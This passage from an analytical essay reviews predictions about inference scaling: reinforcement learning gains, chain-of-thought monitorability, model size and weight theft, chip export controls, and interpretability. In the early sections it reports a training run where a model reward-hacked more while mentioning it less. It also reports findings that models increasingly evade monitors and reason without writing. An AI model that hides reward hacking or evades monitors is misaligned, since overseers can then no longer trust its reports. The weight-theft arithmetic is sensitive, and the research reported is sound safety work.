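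Google has since published a fairly direct test of Kokotajlo's claim in its safety report for Gemini 4, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The test concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. During a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where Google hid the thoughts, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

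This was one small run, and Google did not use it in any product. But as Kokotajlo had predicted, the model hacked more and wrote about it less.

### How much of the gain came from RL

Kidd came to see increased use of RL as bad news. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord separated two effects of reasoning training. RL can improve a model's performance with a chain of thought of the same length, and it can teach the model to make good use of a much longer one. Ord concluded that most of the improvement had come from the longer chains.

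He also compared the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart, the one in Kidd's post. One half plots accuracy against the computation spent on RL, and the other against the computation spent on each answer. By Ord's reading, the RL line is about half as steep. If a company can get a certain gain from 100 times more inference, it would need about 10,000 times more RL to get the same gain:

100 = 10² for inference, so 10²ˣ² = 10,000 for RL

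This supports the first step of Kidd's oversight argument. If most of the gain depends on long written reasoning, companies have a strong reason to keep using it, and overseers will have plenty of reasoning to read.

The estimate rests on one model's results on one mathematics exam. The effects of RL and longer chains are also hard to separate, because a model without the RL training can't do much with a longer chain. A company pays for RL once but for long chains every time someone uses the model, so a small gain from RL may still justify a large training cost. If the company trains its next model on the output of long chains, as gwern expected, some of their benefit also becomes permanent.

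Companies have spent heavily on RL in any case. OpenAI said that training o3 took about ten times as much computation as training o1. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI said it had used about as much computation on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. RL had previously been a small part of the total, so a company could increase it tenfold without adding much computation overall. If RL and pretraining each use 1 unit of computation, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, more than five times as much.

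### Why monitoring is getting harder

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request. This was somewhat reassuring because it suggests that they would also struggle to keep a secret out of that reasoning. But according to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at shaping its reasoning, better than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

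By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how a model's control over its chain of thought and its ability to solve problems without written reasoning change during development. RL and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve its ability to reason without writing. The researchers, who included Pachocki, called both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but still concluded that models would become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent.

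The effect of pretraining is the hardest to reconcile with Kidd's argument. Developers judge pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and raising that chance to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. Companies try to lower it because models with lower perplexity are generally more capable. draganover collected evidence that lower perplexity also reliably means a model can do more without writing down its reasoning.

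Kidd's prediction was conditional on a ban on reasoning outside language. A ban could stop developers from using Coconut, and a stricter one could cover looped transformers. Neither ban would stop an ordinary model from doing more reasoning without writing it out as its pretraining improves. Pachocki made a similar point in September, saying that monitoring might get harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

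The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, AISI's December report found that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested solved only problems that would take about six minutes. The times are estimates of difficulty, but a nearly sevenfold increase is large even if they are rough.

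AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. Recent models have also become better at evading monitors in some tests, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

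Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Monitoring still works in many cases. A project that takes people days is also much larger than a 40-minute mathematics problem, and a model doing it would probably still need to write a good deal down. AISI considers monitoring useful for now, but has seen no sign that the weakening will reverse by itself.

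## Model size, theft, chip controls and interpretability

Kidd's predictions about theft and interpretability both assume that inference scaling makes frontier models smaller than they would otherwise be.

### How big the models are

An early sign in Kidd's favour was that OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model at the time, in February 2025 and stopped offering it to developers less than five months later. A commenter on Kidd's post had noticed that the best models of 2024 were smaller than those of 2023, and predicted that the age of trillion-parameter models was "very likely over".

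It wasn't. These are the sizes of three open-weight reasoning models, as their developers published them:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |

The French company Mistral released another trillion-parameter model, Large 4, in October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models, so outsiders estimate them from clues such as price and speed.

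Kidd was comparing a reasoning model with an equally good model that answers directly, which nobody has built, so none of this refutes him. But absolute size is what matters for theft, and frontier models are still large.

The last column of the table is a bigger problem for Kidd. All three models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Kidd expected a small file that would be expensive to run. With this design, a thief has to copy a trillion parameters, but the model uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so the file is large and each token costs little to process.

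### Upload limits

Under an upload limit, the cap on data leaving a data centre, the time a thief needs is:

days = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bytes the thief can send per day

Kidd's point is that a thief can steal a smaller model faster. The invented GPT-6 from earlier has two trillion parameters, and the invented o5 has 200 billion. At one byte per parameter, a thief who can copy out 10 GB a day unnoticed would need 200 days to steal GPT-6 and 20 days to steal o5. To make o5 take as long to steal as GPT-6, the company would have to limit the thief to 1 GB a day.

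The company may be able to do that, however, because o5 also sends out less text. It needs ten times as much computation per answer, so the same computers answer a tenth as many questions. Suppose that GPT-6 sends its users 100 GB of text a day, that the company sets its limit at the normal traffic, and that a thief can disguise a tenth of the traffic:

| Model | File | Normal traffic per day | Thief's share per day | Days to steal |
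|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 2,000 GB | 100 GB | 10 GB | 200 |
| o5, users see only the answer | 200 GB | 10 GB | 1 GB | 200 |
| o5, users see all the reasoning | 200 GB | 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 2 |

If the company hides the model's reasoning, the effects of the smaller file and the lower limit cancel out. If it shows users the whole chain of thought, the limit has to be so loose that it hardly protects the weights. Kidd's worry therefore depends less on the size of the model than on how much of its reasoning the company shows users.

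A reader on the EA Forum, where Kidd also published the post, concluded that companies should concentrate on securing the data centres themselves. Either of these models fits on a pocket-sized portable drive, which an employee could carry out despite an upload limit.

### Who could use a stolen model

Kidd's counterweight was that few thieves could afford to run what they stole. The unilateralist's curse gives this some force. If each of n groups has an independent chance p of using a model for an attack, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

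1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 10% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred. A model so expensive that only ten of the hundred can run it would be much less dangerous, even if the ten are no more responsible than the rest.

Ord agrees that expensive inference makes stolen weights less valuable, but *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds an exception. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need good answers to only a handful of questions, so paying thousands of dollars for each is no great obstacle. Longer reasoning could also let weaker models give those answers. High running costs mainly deter people who need to use a model at scale, and those costs have been falling fast.

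Most people who want to misuse a model don't have to steal one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. For many purposes, a thief therefore gains a few months over someone who waits for a comparable open-weight model. A thief would gain more by taking one of the stronger models that companies haven't released.

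Another route is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, would take up 40 GB, or 2% of the hypothetical GPT-6 file. An upload limit can't stop this because the data leaves the data centre as ordinary answers to paying customers.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported. One US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, so whatever they learn from American models can soon reach everyone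 else.

CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

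Kidd was probably right that a terrorist group would struggle to make full use of a stolen frontier model. But theft was the wrong concern for ordinary misuse, because the number of groups capable of it depends on the best model that anyone can download or rent. Inference scaling has not kept that number small. Theft still matters where a government might steal a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release.

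The US government has dropped export controls on certain model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced these controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the controls in November 2026.

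### Why running a model depends on memory

Kidd thought that if a government stole a frontier model, the country with more chips and electricity might still win, because it could run the model more. This makes chip exports matter for inference as well as training. US controls on them date from 2022, when training was the main concern.

To process a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and calculate with them. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens per fetch, and its speed of calculation is the limit. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token and spends much of its time waiting for memory.

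Nvidia's H100, which the US did not allow China to buy when Kidd wrote, can read 3.4 terabytes a second from memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within the rules, can read 4.0. For a single user and a model that fills 70 GB, the upper limits are:

H100: 3,400 ÷ 70 ≈ 49 tokens a second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's calculating speed, yet it comes out nearly 18% faster. Somala reported a similar advantage, 20%, in *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

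Long reasoning requires more from a chip's memory. The model stores a record of every earlier token in the key-value cache, and the chip reads the whole cache to produce each new token. The cache grows with the chain of thought and can become larger than the model. Somala reports that chips use only about 10% of their computing capacity when generating text, compared with 30–50% in training. Computing speed has also grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold, so old chips stay useful for inference long after they are obsolete for training.

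The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each fetch of the parameters can be shared among them and calculating speed then matters more. DeepSeek also found a way to shrink the cache by over 90%, which helps the H100 more than the H20 on short and medium-length tasks. Memory remains the bottleneck on very long tasks, which are the ones inference scaling relies on.

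Somala goes further, arguing that China could come out ahead even with far fewer chips. DeepSeek's R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, so a country with a fifteenth of the hardware but thirty times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is doubtful because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could copy them.

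### The H20 and its successors

US rules rate chips mainly by total processing performance, which multiplies the operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. This measure excludes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could legally sell China the H20, which was better than the H100 at inference. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024 and that most of them probably went to China.

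In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, asked the US government to block sales of a further 1.3 million Nvidia H20 chips to China, worth $16 billion, and to make memory bandwidth one of the measures used in export controls. The government had already told Nvidia on 9 April, less than three months after Kidd's post, that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, according to a company filing. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the decision cost it $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

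The official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP had made a similar case, calculating that buyers could stay within the supercomputer rule only by spreading the order over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 chips each. It thought this unlikely because AI data centres benefit so much from scale. This is true for training, but Somala points out that inference runs well on small, scattered clusters, so a buyer who wanted the chips for inference might have been able to obey the rule and still use them all.

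In July the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reported. In December President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and better memory.

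The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would deny applications, but would now consider each one case by case if the chip fell below limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth. An exporter could send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to American customers, and a US laboratory had to test samples of each shipment.

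As Kidd had predicted, the regulations had adapted to include a measure that matters for inference, bandwidth. The change also loosened the controls, since the government set the limit at 6,500 GB a second, well above the H200's 4,800.

Beijing approved the purchases in March, according to The Decoder. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason.

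### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them in another country and receiving the results over the internet. The US government responded in November with a rule that closes this way around the controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. They also need one for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

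Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "a large amount" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H200s or the same number of H100s. IFP notes that the two chips contain the same processor, but the H200's memory makes it better at inference. For this threshold, the new rule returns to measuring raw calculating speed.

The threshold also fits training better than inference. A site with 760 H200s is far too small to train a frontier model. But eight H200s have enough memory for a trillion parameters at one byte each, so the site could hold about 90 copies of such a model, each serving many users. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unit, as a large training run requires. Separate copies of a model can run independently, so a customer could perhaps rent from several unconnected sites and stay below the limit at each.

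Nvidia nevertheless paused shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia within ten days, according to press reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Many restricted chips had already reached China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips.

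### Chips built for inference

An EA Forum reader responded to Kidd's prediction about specialised chips by noting that many chip start-ups, such as Etched and MatX, were focusing on inference. The reader thought this would make export controls harder.

Nvidia made the biggest move. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $20 billion to license the inference-chip designs of a company called Groq and hire many of its staff, according to a letter from US senators Warren and Blumenthal. By March it had a product, the Groq 3. According to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), the chip relies mainly on SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself, instead of the stacks of high-bandwidth memory on which the H20 and H200 depend.

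The bandwidth limit in the January rule applies to DRAM, the kind of memory found in those stacks. IFP's other suggestion was to restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory. A chip that relies on SRAM instead could avoid both restrictions however fast it ran a model. Regulators would then have to rely on processing performance, the measure that had failed with the H20.

This has not been tested in China. In March, Nvidia's chief executive said a report that the company was preparing Groq chips for China was "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). Nvidia denied a similar report in August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026).

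Controls on inference chips are also weaker because China can make some of its own. The Decoder reports that Nvidia faces more competition in China for inference than for training. Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of the H100's inference performance in 2025, although IFP expected Huawei to run short of parts after about a million chips.

Kidd also warned that specialised chips could complicate security features built into the hardware. IFP favours one that checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The check is useful only if manufacturers adopt it, so the government would have to persuade each new maker of inference chips to do so.

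The EA Forum reader's forecast looks sound so far. Kidd's was safer because he said only that chip controls would have to adapt. The controls have changed several times since, but the largest changes followed trade negotiations and alarm about smuggling more closely than any new understanding of inference.

### Interpretability

Kidd was unsure whether a smaller model would be easier to interpret, because it has fewer neurons to label, or harder, because it has more superposition (overlap between concepts).

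A model represents a concept, roughly, as a direction in the space of its activations. The number of activations at each step is the model's width. A model with a width of two can store two concepts at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other. A third has to overlap with at least one of them, and a researcher looking for one concept will then pick up traces of another. When the number of concepts is much larger than the width, their average squared overlap can't be much less than 1 ÷ width.

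This allows a rough estimate of Kidd's two effects. Suppose a company makes a model ten times smaller by reducing its width and number of layers in proportion. The parameter count grows with width² × layers, so each has to shrink by a factor of the cube root of ten, about 2.15. The number of neurons grows with width × layers, so it falls by a factor of 4.6, leaving researchers about a fifth as many to label. The minimum overlap rises by a factor of 2.15, which means about twice as much interference. Nobody knows how much harder the extra interference would make the work.

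Liu, Liu and Gore's *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives some reason to think the second effect is real. They argue that larger models make fewer errors largely because their concepts overlap less, and found the expected relationship between width and error in several families of open models. But they did not measure how hard the models were to interpret.

Researchers now train a second network to separate a model's overlapping activations into a much larger set of features, each ideally standing for one concept. They seldom label single neurons. Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet this way in 2024, so the method can be applied to a large model, although the set was far from complete.

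The length of the reasoning may be the greater obstacle to interpretability. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features combined to produce particular answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had not extended it beyond about 100 tokens. OpenAI's o3 used 56,000 tokens in a single attempt at an ARC-AGI puzzle.

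Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *Thought Anchors*, studying a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. To measure a sentence's influence, they had the model continue its reasoning many times from just before that sentence, and compared the answers with those it gave when the sentence was kept. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to have more influence than those that carried out a calculation.

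One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit becomes four binary digits, which suggests 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The sentence that leads the model to check its first guess affects the answer more than the arithmetic that follows.

The method makes a long chain of thought easier to navigate, but it takes a lot of compute. With 100 continuations for each sentence, a chain of 150 sentences needs 15,000 continuations. The researchers also worked with fairly small open models. Because the method starts from sentences, it can't reveal much about reasoning that a model never writes down.

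Settling Kidd's question would require comparing a small model that reasons at length with a large one that performs equally well without doing so. No study has done this, so he was right to be unsure. His two effects both concern the size of the network. He did not mention the length of the reasoning, which grows with inference scaling whatever the model's size.
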